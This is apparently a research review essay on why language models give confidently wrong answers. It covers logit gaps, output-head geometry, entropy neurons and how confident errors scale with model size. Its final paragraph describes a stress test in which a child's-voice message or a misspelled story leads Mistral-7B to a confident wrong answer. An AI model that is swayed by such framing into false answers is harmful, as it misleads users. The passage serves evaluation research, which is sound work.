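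The loss followed the predicted curve closely. Liu and colleagues subtracted a constant fitted separately for each model, and the four models' losses then fell along nearly the same line when plotted against τ, with exponents near 1/3. On logarithmic axes, a single line explained 98% of the variation, compared with 93% when the losses were plotted against the number of steps. Three OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, gave similar loss curves, but Liu and colleagues report no logit spreads for them.

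In Pythia, the spread of the logits first grew with an exponent close to 1/3, then stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the continued fall to rotation, in which the weights change direction and put more probability on the right tokens without increasing the overall spread.

Liu and colleagues link the plateau to weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step and which Pythia's developers used a fair amount of. When they added weight decay to the teacher–student model, they saw the same pattern: the student's β barely grew, while its loss still followed the one-third law. This makes weight decay a plausible cause, but they did not train a Pythia model without it. The spread could also have levelled off because it was approaching the value that best fits the text.

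The gap between the top two logits can keep widening after the spread of the logits plateaus. Four logits of 3, 3, 0 and 0 have a standard deviation of 1.5 and no gap between the top two. Logits of 3.46, 0, 0 and 0 have the same standard deviation and a gap of 3.46. Rotation could move a model's logits from the first set to something like the second, and the falling loss suggests that a change like this happened on tokens the model predicted correctly. Nobody has published the top-two gap on wrong answers across these checkpoints.

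### Growing logits that leave the gap alone

Other recent work treats growing output logits mainly as a cause of failed training runs. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) traces the failures to rounding errors, which the exponentials in softmax make worse. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) notes that the problem was first noticed during the training of PaLM, a large Google model.

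Some of this growth doesn't affect confidence. One remedy subtracts the average row of the LM head from every row after each training step. For any hidden state, this subtracts the same amount from every logit, so the probabilities and the gaps between logits stay the same, but the logits can become much smaller.

*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) measured the shift shared by all logits separately from the spread around it, in training runs modelled on Google's Gemma 3 1B. When the standard optimiser AdamW updated the LM head, the raw logits were substantially larger than the centred ones, which have the shared shift removed. The two were nearly equal when the updates left out the shared direction. Reports of very large logits in pretraining are therefore weak evidence for wide gaps. Liu and colleagues' measurements avoid this problem because they use the standard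 deviation, which does not change when all logits shift by the same amount.

### Does the gap grow "without bound"?

Liu and colleagues explain why the logit gap would grow during part of training, and the spread in Pythia grew at about the rate they predicted. Their theory and data don't support unbounded growth, because β stops at β* in the theory and the Pythia spread stopped growing well before training ended.

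Soudry and colleagues provide a better basis for the claim, for facts with only one continuation and training without weight decay. Even a little weight decay limits the gap. Suppose training widens such a gap, Δ, at a rate of e^−Δ, and weight decay of strength ω shrinks it at a rate of ωΔ. The two rates balance at a gap of about 5.2 when ω is 0.001 and about 7.2 when it is 0.0001. Real optimisers are more complicated, so these figures only illustrate how weakly the limit depends on the amount of decay.

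Liang and colleagues can explain the models they measured without assuming that the logit gap grows without limit. Entropy falls below 0.1 at a gap of about 5, both ceilings are higher than that, and the law for C works with whatever mean gap a model has. They need the gap to keep growing only to predict that C will keep rising in larger models.

### From training time to model size

That prediction rests on a short chain of reasoning. Developers who spend computing power efficiently train larger models for longer, so Liang and colleagues take τ to be proportional to the number of parameters N. If the logit scale grows as τ^(1/3), and the mean gap on wrong answers grows in step with it, then

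$$\bar{\Delta} \propto N^{1/3}$$

They report that this fits the Qwen2.5 family with an r² of at least 0.94. Because r² measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever its slope, the table also gives the slopes. The last column comes from a least-squares fit to the logarithms of the published mean gaps, using all five Qwen2.5 sizes and all four Falcon3 sizes.

| Family and benchmark | Sizes (billions) | Δ̄, smallest to largest | Growth | Growth if Δ̄ ∝ N^(1/3) | Fitted exponent |
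|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 0.5–14 | 0.86 to 3.01 | 3.5× | 3.0× | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, NQ-Open | 0.5–14 | 0.95 to 4.02 | 4.2× | 3.0× | 0.43 |
| Falcon3, TriviaQA | 1–10 | 1.06 to 1.82 | 1.7× | 2.2× | 0.20 |
| Falcon3, NQ-Open | 1–10 | 1.26 to 2.01 | 1.6× | 2.2× | 0.13 |

The Qwen2.5 exponents are compatible with 1/3, given the small number of model sizes. The Falcon3 exponents are lower, and on NQ-Open the gap falls from 1.69 for the 3-billion-parameter model to 1.35 for the 7-billion one.

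Differences between families are also large. On TriviaQA, Falcon3-7B has a mean gap of 1.44, Qwen2.5-7B 1.96 and Mistral-7B 2.61. By the cube-root rule, raising the gap from 1.44 to 2.61 should take six times as many parameters, but all three models have about 7 billion.

#### The Qwen2.5 models had similar amounts of data

The fit in Qwen2.5 is surprising because its developers don't seem to have trained the larger models on more text. According to Alibaba Cloud, they pretrained every Qwen2.5 language model on a dataset of "up to 18 trillion tokens". That could mean that some models had less, but *YuLan-Mini* (2024), a paper on a rival small model, lists 18 trillion tokens for both the 0.5-billion-parameter and 1.5-billion-parameter models. If training data had grown in proportion to model size, with 18 trillion tokens for the 14-billion model, the 0.5-billion model would have had only about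 0.64 trillion.

Even training in proportion to size would not make τ proportional to N, because τ adds up learning rates and larger models usually need lower ones. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fitted formulas for the best settings from a large set of pretraining runs. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the best learning rate was proportional to N^−0.713 D^0.307, and the best batch size, the number of tokens per step, to D^0.571. The first formula gives only the peak rate. As *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) points out, all the runs used the same schedule, a short rise followed by a smooth decline, so the sum of the rates is roughly proportional to the peak times the number of steps. There are D divided by the batch size steps, which gives

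$$\tau \propto N^{-0.713} D^{0.307} \times D^{0.429} = N^{-0.713} D^{0.736}$$

If D grows in proportion to N, τ barely grows, scaling as N^0.02. If D stays the same, as it apparently did in Qwen2.5, τ would shrink by a factor of 11 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The one-third law would then make the gap less than half as wide, but the measured gap more than tripled.

This calculation assumes that the Qwen team chose learning rates close to optimal, and *YuLan-Mini* notes that the team has not fully published its training details. It also assumes that a given τ has the same effect in models of every size. Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, moves each weight by an amount set largely by the learning rate. In a wider model each logit sums over more weights, so the same learning rate can move it further. Liu and colleagues include such effects in a constant, which the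 Pythia loss curves suggest did not vary much with size. Liang and colleagues need the same assumption to get from τ to N, so the uncertainty affects their result too.

#### Two of the Falcon3 models learned from a larger one

Falcon3 is an even poorer test of training time. According to Hugging Face's *Falcon3* (2024), the developers pretrained only the 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, on 14 trillion tokens. They made the 10-billion model by duplicating some of its layers and training on another 2 trillion tokens. For the 1- and 3-billion models, they used pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, with fewer than 100 billion tokens. They pruned the 7-billion model to get the 3-billion one, according to Hugging Face's *Falcon3-3B-Base* page.

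Distillation usually replaces the target y_i in the gradient with the larger model's probability. The gradient then stops widening the gap once the small model reproduces the large model's gap, regardless of how long training lasts. On TriviaQA, Falcon3-3B has a mean gap of 1.39, close to Falcon3-7B's 1.44, although its own training used less than 1% as many tokens. Inheritance of the gap from the larger model explains this more naturally than τ does.

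The step from 7 to 10 billion parameters is closer to a test of longer training, since the larger model is a continuation of the smaller one. Training tokens rose by a seventh, which at a constant learning rate would widen the gap by about 5%. The actual gap widened by 26% on TriviaQA and 49% on NQ-Open, so the added layers or the instruction tuning that followed probably account for more of the change than the extra training.

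#### The spread of all logits is a different quantity

The last step in the argument equates two measurements. Liu and colleagues measured the standard deviation of every logit, averaged over ordinary web text, whereas Δ̄ is the difference between the top two logits, averaged over questions that the model got wrong. In the teacher–student model, both rise together because a single β scales them, but in a language model, rotation can change one without changing the other.

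The set of wrong answers also changes with model size. Qwen2.5-14B missed fewer than half as many TriviaQA questions as Qwen2.5-0.5B, so their mean gaps are averages over different questions. If the larger model mostly corrected errors where the smaller model's logit gap was small, the mean gap on the remaining errors would rise even if no individual gap had widened.

The absolute gap sizes don't match either. With 32,000 independent Gaussian logits, the top-two gap averages about a quarter of the standard deviation, so the minimum β* of 6.87 corresponds to a gap of about 1.6. Qwen2.5-14B averages nearly twice that on its wrong TriviaQA answers. The Gaussian model may describe the top logits poorly, and instruction tuning, which the theory leaves out, could also have sharpened them.

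### Size without longer training

The logit gap could widen with model size even if the number of training tokens stayed the same. A larger model predicts text better after the same amount of training, and where the right continuation is nearly certain, better prediction means a wider gap. This would fit the Qwen2.5 family, whose models differ in size but were apparently trained on the same amount of data.

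A small experiment by Liang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained networks of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to memorise 500 made-up codes, and tested them on 200 entities that were not in the training set. The share of confident answers to the unseen entities rose from 52% in the narrowest network to 99% in the widest. Every network trained for 100,000 steps, so longer training cannot explain the increase. The comparison with language models is loose, however, because the networks' accuracy fell from 90% to 55% as width increased, whereas larger language models answer more questions correctly.

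Forecasts depend heavily on what drives the growth. A Qwen2.5 model with 140 billion parameters would be ten times the size of the largest one tested. At the same TriviaQA cutoff of 4.75, its C would be 48% if the mean gap kept growing as N^(1/3) and reached 6.5. C would be 37% if the gap grew with Falcon3's exponent of 0.20 and reached 4.8, and about 21% if the gap stayed at its present 3.01.

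## Why does the output layer look certain about questions the model cannot answer?

Training widens the logit gap on facts in the training text. Confident errors require wide gaps on other questions too, including those whose answers the model never learned. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the LM head, which they say gives familiar and unfamiliar questions the same wide gap. The head's geometry allows this but doesn't guarantee it.

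### The gap as a projection

If the top two tokens are a and b, with rows w_a and w_b in the head, the gap for a last hidden state h is

$$\Delta = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h$$

The gap depends only on how far h extends in the direction from w_b to w_a. In a model whose hidden states have 2,048 entries, h can move in 2,047 other directions without changing the gap between these two tokens, although a third token may overtake them. The formula does not include the distance from h to the hidden states of known facts.

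In a two-dimensional example, let w_a be (1, 0) and w_b be (−1, 0), so the gap is twice the first coordinate of h. Suppose the model can answer one question whose answer is a, at h = (3, 0), and another whose answer is b, at h = (−3, 0). The last two columns of the table show what happens if the model first rescales h to a length of 3.

| Hidden state | Distance to nearest known fact | Gap | Top probability | Gap after rescaling | Top probability after rescaling |
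|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact, (3, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0.998 | 6 | 0.998 |
| Unfamiliar question, (0, 1) | 3.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar question, (3, 9) | 9 | 6 | 0.998 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Without rescaling, the state at (3, 9) is the farthest from both facts, yet it produces answer *a* with the same confidence as the known fact does. The state at (0, 1) is much closer to both facts and gives the two answers equal probability.

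Language models usually rescale the hidden state to a standard length just before the head. This shrinks the first coordinate of the distant state from 3 to 0.95, and the gap shrinks with it. But rescaling doesn't rule out confident answers far from known facts. The states (2, 2.24) and (2, −2.24) both have a length of 3 and a gap of 4, but they are 4.5 apart. If only one of them belongs to a known fact, the output is equally confident for both.

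### An older result about image classifiers

Image classifiers can have a similar problem. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) examines networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each.

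Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outward along a straight line, which eventually stays inside a single region. From there, every logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top two keeps growing. Hein and colleagues proved that the top probability approaches one for almost any starting input, under a very mild condition on the network. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, slows this but doesn't prevent it.

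Radial basis function networks, by contrast, use features that measure closeness to stored training examples. These features fade to zero with distance from those examples, so all the logits approach zero and the classes become about equally likely.

The theorem requires inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum, or to language models, which take tokens from a fixed vocabulary and rescale their hidden states. Hein and colleagues also lowered the network's confidence far from the real images without replacing the linear output layer. They filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them.

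Liang and colleagues trained small networks to memorise 500 codes, and the results were much as the theorem would suggest. In the widest network, mean entropy was 0.26 for entities in the training set and 0.004 for unseen ones, so the output was more certain about the unfamiliar entities. In the narrowest network, the figures were much closer, at 0.35 and 0.29. The widest network is the clearest case of an output layer whose certainty gives no sign that the model lacks the answer, but large language models differ from these networks in architecture and training.

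### Invented codes for unseen entities

The made-up-code experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was a larger version of this test. Liang and colleagues taught the model the codes of the 1,600 invented entities with LoRA adapters. An adapter keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction that is added to some of the weight matrices. In the main version, they phrased the questions in 53 ways, and each entity appeared about 950 times during training.

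They call the head fixed because it is the same for every question once pretraining ends. In this experiment it also stayed frozen during the training on codes, because the adapters changed only the layers below it.

When Liang and colleagues asked about entities outside the set, the model refused to answer without an adapter but invented a five-digit code with one. The same head produced both outputs, so the difference must have come from the hidden states. A refusal begins with an ordinary token, which a fixed linear head can select whenever the hidden state h points towards that token's row.

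The table gives results for an adapter in the feedforward layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Entropy is calculated for the first digit of the code and would be 3.32 bits if all ten digits were equally likely.

| Question | Number | Correct | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned entity, familiar wording | 200 | 100% | 0.000 |
| Learned entity, new wording | 50 | 100% | 0.000 |
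| Learned entity, with a conflicting code in the prompt | 50 | 32% | 0.111 |
| Unseen entity | 100 | 0% | 0.382 |
| Unseen entity, with its code in the prompt | 50 | 0% | 0.486 |

These averages contradict the claim that the head gives both kinds of question the same gap. The gap was about 17 for learned codes. The same gap on unseen entities would have made their entropy almost zero, but their entropy averaged 0.38 bits. Entropy distinguished learned from unseen entities with an AUROC of 0.981, and it failed as a warning only for the roughly 13% of invented codes where it was near zero.

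The conflict row shows that entropy can also be low when the model gets a learned fact wrong. When the prompt gave a different code from the stored one, the share of digits matching the stored code fell from about 77% at the first position to near chance at the fifth, while entropy stayed flat throughout.

#### Where the invented codes come from

Roughly a third of the invented codes were exact copies of codes that belonged to other entities, 17 to 21 times as many as expected by chance. Mistaken identity probably explains some of these copies, but not most of them. In such cases, the hidden state for an unseen entity lands near that of a learned one, and the head outputs the learned entity's code. About 16% of the copied codes belonged to the nearest stored entity, compared with the 0.06% expected from picking among 1,600 entities at random.

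The rest look like a general tendency to produce codes from the training set. One version of the model gave 95991 for both E002003 and E002004. When Liang and colleagues made the adapter eight times larger in separate runs with a single question format, the share of invented codes copied from the training set rose from 31% to 80.5%. They suggest that a larger adapter pushes more hidden states into the region where the head outputs training codes.

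Mistaking an unseen query for a stored fact does seem to make the model's output more certain. Liang and colleagues followed the hidden states of 60 unseen queries as the model wrote its answers. Entropy averaged 0.16 in the 31 cases where the state drifted to a stored fact, and 0.44 in the 29 where it did not settle on any. The proportion that drifts depends on how drift is measured. Using distances at the first digit, they found that only 9 of 100 unseen queries were heading for a stored fact.

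### From made-up codes to ordinary facts

The experiment's big advantage over tests on real facts is that the researchers know exactly which codes the model learned. But its training differs from pretraining in ways that probably encourage confident errors.

Most importantly, the code training did little or nothing to discourage confident answers about unknown entities. Each entity in the training data had one correct code, repeated until the model learned it. Liang and colleagues write that the data contained no refusals, but one of their appendices lists 1,000 examples of refusals for unknown entities. Even if the appendix is right, refusals made up less than 1% of the examples, too few to stop the model from inventing codes.

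In pretraining, models often have to predict facts they haven't learned yet. Suppose a text gives the birthday of someone the model has never encountered, and treat the date as one token. Spreading the probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats. Putting 0.9988 on one random date and spreading the rest evenly gives an average loss of 12.6 nats. Pretraining therefore penalises confident guesses heavily, as long as the texts contain enough such cases for the model to learn when it is guessing.

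The adapter also damaged other abilities. The model copied a code from the prompt more than 99% of the time without it, but never did so for unseen entities with the adapter shown in the table. The loss of refusals may be part of the same damage. If so, the experiment is better evidence of what narrow fine-tuning does than of how a model stores facts learned in pretraining.

Without an adapter, the same model answered 196 ordinary questions about capitals, languages and continents. Its entropy averaged 2.16 on right answers and 2.56 on wrong ones. Entropy distinguished poorly between the two, with an AUROC of 0.622, but saturation can't be the main reason because entropy was high on both. A prompt such as "The capital of Palau is" can continue in many ways besides naming a city, which may explain some of the uncertainty on right answers.

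On the trivia benchmarks, though, Qwen2.5-3B was confident in 4.9% of its wrong answers on TriviaQA and 11.7% on NQ-Open. The NQ-Open rate is close to the 13% for invented codes, so confident errors at roughly this rate are not limited to the code task, though the causes may differ. Liang and colleagues report mean logit gaps only for wrong answers on these benchmarks, so their data don't show whether right answers had the same gaps.

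### Can a linear head express doubt?

A linear head can produce an uncertain output. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, proved that a head can give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision, if the hidden state has at least two entries. This is possible because the tokens' rows in the head's weight matrix can sit at different points on a circle. A hidden state that points at one of them makes that token the most likely, and lengthening the state raises the token's probability from almost even with the others to almost one.

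Basri and Jacobs (2026) extended this to several tokens at once in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, showing that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. A model unsure about the capital of Palau could therefore give Koror 40% and Ngerulmud 35% without any change to the design of the output layer, as long as the layers below supply a hidden state that produces those probabilities.

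Most of the compression that Liang and colleagues attribute to the head, from thousands of dimensions to a logit gap, happens after it. The head turns the 2,048 numbers of the hidden state h into tens of thousands of logits, and different hidden states give different logits unless some direction of h affects none of them. Entropy then reduces the logits to one number, so the full list could still contain a sign of unfamiliarity that entropy misses.

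Uncertainty may still be hard to learn in training. Each logit receives its own gradient, and the combined gradient passes backwards through the output head to the layers below. Godey and Artzi measured this in five model families and found that 95% to 99% of the gradient's size is lost in the head. In one large Llama model, the gradient for the token that actually came next kept its direction, and the gradients for the next few tokens were much weaker but still recognisable. The rest was mostly noise. Learning to spread probability over hundreds of birthdays depends on many small gradients, so this loss could affect it more than learning to raise the probability of a single token.

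Godey and Artzi also built a toy language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A hidden state with two entries is enough to express this language, and their model had 576, but with 131,072 symbols it failed to learn the language at any learning rate they tried. Their result shows that a model may fail to learn an output that its head could easily express, though they didn't test whether the same bottleneck makes models overconfident about unfamiliar facts.

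### Neurons that lower confidence

Some language models have neurons that lower their confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies such neurons in the last feedforward layer, called entropy neurons. They have unusually large output weights but barely affect the logits directly.

They work through the rescaling step before the head:

1. In GPT-2 Small, the hidden state has 768 entries. Moving it along about a dozen directions changes almost none of the logits.
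2. An entropy neuron adds a large vector along those directions, which makes the hidden state longer.
3. The final normalisation shrinks the whole state back to its standard length, including the parts that do affect the logits.
4. All the gaps between logits narrow together. The order of the tokens stays almost the same, but entropy rises.

The second coordinate in the two-dimensional example has the same effect. It doesn't contribute directly to the gap, but raising it from 0 to 9 cuts the rescaled gap from 6 to 1.9.

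Stolfo and colleagues tested the explanation by setting each neuron to its average value, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect of the six entropy neurons they selected, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

Entropy neurons reduce the loss from confident mistakes. When GPT-2 Small processed "Mes" in a text about skin treatments, it confidently predicted "otherapy", which was wrong at that point. One entropy neuron activated and limited the loss. Across many tokens, the same neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented very high losses on confident wrong ones. The researchers also gave the model sequences of 100 tokens followed by exact copies, which makes the second half easy to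 predict. Capping this neuron's activation at its earlier average lowered entropy in the second half by up to 70%.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that GPT-2 models became overconfident when researchers removed the normalisation that these neurons depend on. Switching off three such neurons in a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that still had normalisation gave it the same entropy as the version without it. A small difference in loss remained, so the neurons explain only part of the overconfidence.

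So a language model can lower its confidence without changing the head, which weakens the argument that a fixed linear head must give wide gaps everywhere. It is less clear how much these neurons help with unfamiliar facts because, as *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out, the evidence on what activates them comes from repeated text. They may also do more than regulate confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that disabling them had a larger effect than disabling random neurons on whether models relied on the prompt or on stored knowledge.

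Entropy neurons also do not seem to explain how instruction tuning affects confidence. According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), base models and their further-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties.

### Information that the head fails to use

A hidden state may contain the information needed for a good answer in directions that have little effect on the relevant logits. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* reports that models computed the right count in counting tasks, but encoded it in directions perpendicular to the head's rows for the digits. A correction to the head that changed about 0.001% of the model's parameters raised counting accuracy by up to 80% across six models. This shows that a trained head can fail to use information in the hidden state, although the information here was a number rather than a sign of doubt.

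Ruscio and Thompson (2026) originally argued, in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, that models detect uncertain inputs but encode the uncertainty in directions that hardly affect the output. The current version, retitled *On the Tip of the Tongue*, no longer makes this claim. It also corrects an error in an earlier draft, where the code normalised the final hidden state twice. For one model, the logits calculated from the twice-normalised state had the same top token as the model's real output only 16% of the time.

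In their revised work, Ruscio and Thompson studied why a model produces the wrong first token for an answer. They gave eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same 500 questions from PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure facts. When they applied the output head to the middle layers, the right token scored above a set of decoys in 23% to 42% of the failures. Some information about the right answer was therefore present in earlier layers but did not determine the output.

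They then edited the final hidden state so that it extended as far towards the right token's row as it typically does when the model answers correctly. This made the right token the top choice in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for random edits of the same size. Resetting the wrong token's support to a typical level worked in only 3% to 8% of failures. Most of these errors therefore occurred because the hidden state gave the right token too little support. The test did not measure whether the model could have signalled doubt, and the edit requires knowing the answer in advance. Even with the edit, only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct.

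A general preference for common tokens would typically supply less than half of the logit lead behind a confident wrong answer. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final hidden states over all 500 questions and passed the average through the head. The resulting logits were higher for more common tokens. They favoured the wrong token over the right one in 67% to 82% of failures, with a mean advantage of 1.1 to 2.0 logits across all failures. A confident error needs a lead of about 5 logits over every other token, and the rest of that lead has to come from the hidden state that the particular question produces.

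## Does the confident share of wrong answers grow with model size?

In their main test, Liang and colleagues asked each of 12 instruction-tuned models 1,500 questions from TriviaQA and 1,500 from NQ-Open. The table gives the accuracy and confident fraction C they report, and the undetectable error rate U, which is the error rate multiplied by C.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | C | U | NQ-Open accuracy | C | U |
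|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.9% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 17.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.2% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 19.5% | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0% | 7.1% | 3.2% | 26.9% | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.0% | 21.2% | 6.8% | 34.1% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Falcon3-1B | 25.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Falcon3-3B | 30.6% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 15.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
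| Falcon3-7B | 54.5% | 2.5% | 1.1% | 24.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Falcon3-10B | 61.6% | 6.4% | 2.5% | 26.1% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 21.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 40.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.9% | 20.2% | 6.1% | 31.2% | 11.9% | 8.2% |

In Qwen2.5, C rises with each increase in model size, from 0.3% to 21.2% on TriviaQA and from 0.1% to 27.1% on NQ-Open. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between size and C is 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.85 on NQ-Open, where 1 would mean that a larger model always had a higher C.

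Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has the smallest values of C, made only about four confident errors on TriviaQA and one or two on NQ-Open, so the ratio between its C and that of a larger model is very uncertain. The increase is still much too large to be chance, because Qwen2.5-14B made about 102 confident errors on TriviaQA and 268 on NQ-Open. However, the rise in C between 3 and 7 billion parameters, about 1.5 percentage points on each benchmark, could be sampling error.

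Right answers misgraded as wrong probably explain little of this growth. In the *HACK* hand check, one in forty answers marked wrong was actually right. At that rate, about 12 of Qwen2.5-14B's 480 errors on TriviaQA would be right answers, far fewer than its 102 confident errors.

Some of these values of C differ from those Liang and colleagues used to test their formula, but the differences are at most 1.8 percentage points and don't affect the overall pattern.

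### Does the number of confident errors grow too?

The error rate E falls steadily with size. In a separate run on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, Liang and colleagues tested 17 instruction-tuned models from six families, the largest being Qwen2.5-72B. E was roughly proportional to N^−0.27, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size cuts its errors by about 17%. This fit explained 90% of the variation on logarithmic axes. The exponents for individual families were similar, at −0.23 for Qwen2.5, −0.28 for Falcon3 and −0.18 for SmolLM2.

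For U to rise, C has to grow by at least 21% with each doubling. Between 3 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5's errors on TriviaQA fell by a quarter and C rose by 29%, so the number of confident errors barely changed, from about 49 to 48. C rose here only because the larger model made fewer hesitant errors. From 7 to 14 billion parameters, the number of confident errors doubled while total errors fell from 675 to 480.

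Liang and colleagues report that U grows from under 0.5% in models below 1 billion parameters to about 18% at 14 billion. The 18% is for Qwen2.5-14B on NQ-Open, where it still got two-thirds of the questions wrong. The same model's U on TriviaQA is about 7%.

U cannot keep growing if E keeps falling, because C cannot exceed 100%. The formulas of Liang and colleagues give an estimate of where U would peak. Combining their law for C, e^(−Δ\*/Δ̄), with the cube-root rule for the mean gap Δ̄ and with E ∝ N^−0.27 gives

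$$\frac{d \ln U}{d \ln N} = -0.27 + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{\Delta^*}{\bar{\Delta}}$$

This is zero when Δ\*/Δ̄ is 0.81, which corresponds to a C of about 44%. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 would reach that point at around 100 billion parameters, with U at about 8%. Beyond that size, confident errors would make up a growing share of all errors while becoming rarer overall. The estimate depends on the cube-root rule, which has weak support, so the exact size is unreliable.

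The 17-model run could have tested whether the confident fraction C grows with model size, but Liang and colleagues report C only for models of up to 14 billion parameters, not for the larger Qwen2.5-72B.

### Models of similar size differ widely

Among the three models with about 7 billion parameters, C on TriviaQA is 2.5% for Falcon3, 7.1% for Qwen2.5 and 20.2% for Mistral. That is nearly the range Qwen2.5 covers between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

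Accuracy explains some of this. Mistral-7B is about as accurate on TriviaQA as Qwen2.5-14B and has almost the same C. But SmolLM2-1.7B made about 1 confident error and Qwen2.5-3B made about 49, even though their accuracies are nearly equal, at 40.6% and 40.2%. Mistral's high C also doesn't carry over to NQ-Open, where it is slightly below Qwen2.5-7B's.

SmolLM2 is the clearest exception to the trend. Its C stays near zero, although the larger model has almost five times as many parameters as the smaller one and about twice the accuracy. Liang and colleagues attribute this to a smaller LM head that sharpens the logits less. Their measurements don't fit that explanation well, because on TriviaQA the smaller SmolLM2 model has a wider mean gap than Qwen2.5-0.5B.

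In Falcon3, C on NQ-Open drops from 3.1% at 3 billion parameters to 1.1% at 7 billion, or from about 39 confident errors to about 13. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The mean gap also narrows between these two sizes, which is consistent with C depending on the gap but contradicts the idea that the gap always widens with size.

The evidence for growth within a family comes mostly from Qwen2.5. Mistral contributes only one model, SmolLM2 shows no growth, and the Falcon3 models are not independent of one another because the developers derived some of them from others.

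### Which token did the test measure?

Liang and colleagues measured entropy at the first digit for the made-up codes, but they do not say which token they used for the trivia questions. That choice could change C considerably.

If they measured entropy at the first token of the reply, the result would depend on how the reply began. An instruction-tuned model might answer "Koror" immediately, or it might begin "The capital of Palau is". In the second case, the entropy would describe the choice of "The" and could be near zero even if the model's prediction of the town was highly uncertain. Larger models may follow a fixed format more consistently, which would raise C without any change in their certainty about facts. This could only be part of the explanation, because if Qwen2.5-14B had opened nearly every reply with the same predictable phrase, its C would have been close to 100%.

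Varied openings would have the opposite effect. A model could put nearly all its probability on replies that give the wrong answer "Koror", but split it between those that start with the name and those that start with "The". Its entropy would then be high, so the error would not count as confident. Differences in how model families open their replies could explain some of the variation at 7 billion parameters, and perhaps the near-zero values for SmolLM2.

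Even when an answer has no introductory phrase, its first token may be only part of a name. A model that assigns high probability to a first name but not to any surname would count as confident at the first token but not at the next.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues measured confidence at the first token of the answer itself, skipping introductory tokens such as "The", "answer" and "is". They avoided later tokens because models were often certain of those whether the answer was right or wrong, so averaging over a whole answer would tend to make errors look more confident.

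Answer format also affects how well token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. In one comparison in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the separation was better in all 20 settings when models gave their answer after the label "Guess:". Testing every model with the same clearly marked answer slot would show how much of the trend in C comes from format.

### A network that grows more confident but less accurate

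Liang and colleagues isolated the effect of width, the number of units in a layer, by training small networks to memorise 500 made-up codes. The table gives the results for all five widths, and its last two columns describe the answers for unseen entities.

| Width | Parameters | Accuracy | Mean entropy, unseen entities | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5,008 | 90% | 0.29 | 52% |
| 32 | 15,136 | 78% | 0.14 | 67% |
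| 64 | 50,752 | 66% | 0.06 | 88% |
| 128 | 183,424 | 62% | 0.02 | 96% |
| 256 | 694,528 | 55% | 0.004 | 99% |

This design avoids a weakness of the main test, in which models of different sizes got different questions wrong. The toy networks were all tested on unseen entities, and the wider ones were more confident about them. Width can therefore directly raise confidence on unfamiliar inputs, at least in this kind of network.

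The results don't carry over easily to language models, because accuracy fell as width grew. The widest network had nearly 1,400 parameters for each code it had to memorise, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the fall. Some part of the training may have worked badly for wide networks, and this could also have affected their confidence.

Also, even the narrowest network was confident on 52% of the unseen entities, about twice the highest C of any language model in the main test. The experiment is evidence that width can increase overconfidence, but weaker evidence that it does so in models trained on ordinary text.

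### Do other tests of token probability agree?

To provoke errors on questions a model could answer, Simhi and colleagues added a message in the voice of a child with a school project, or a story about two students, Alice and Bob, with deliberate spelling mistakes. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but after the child's message it answered "J.K. Rowling", with a probability of 0.99 on the first answer token.

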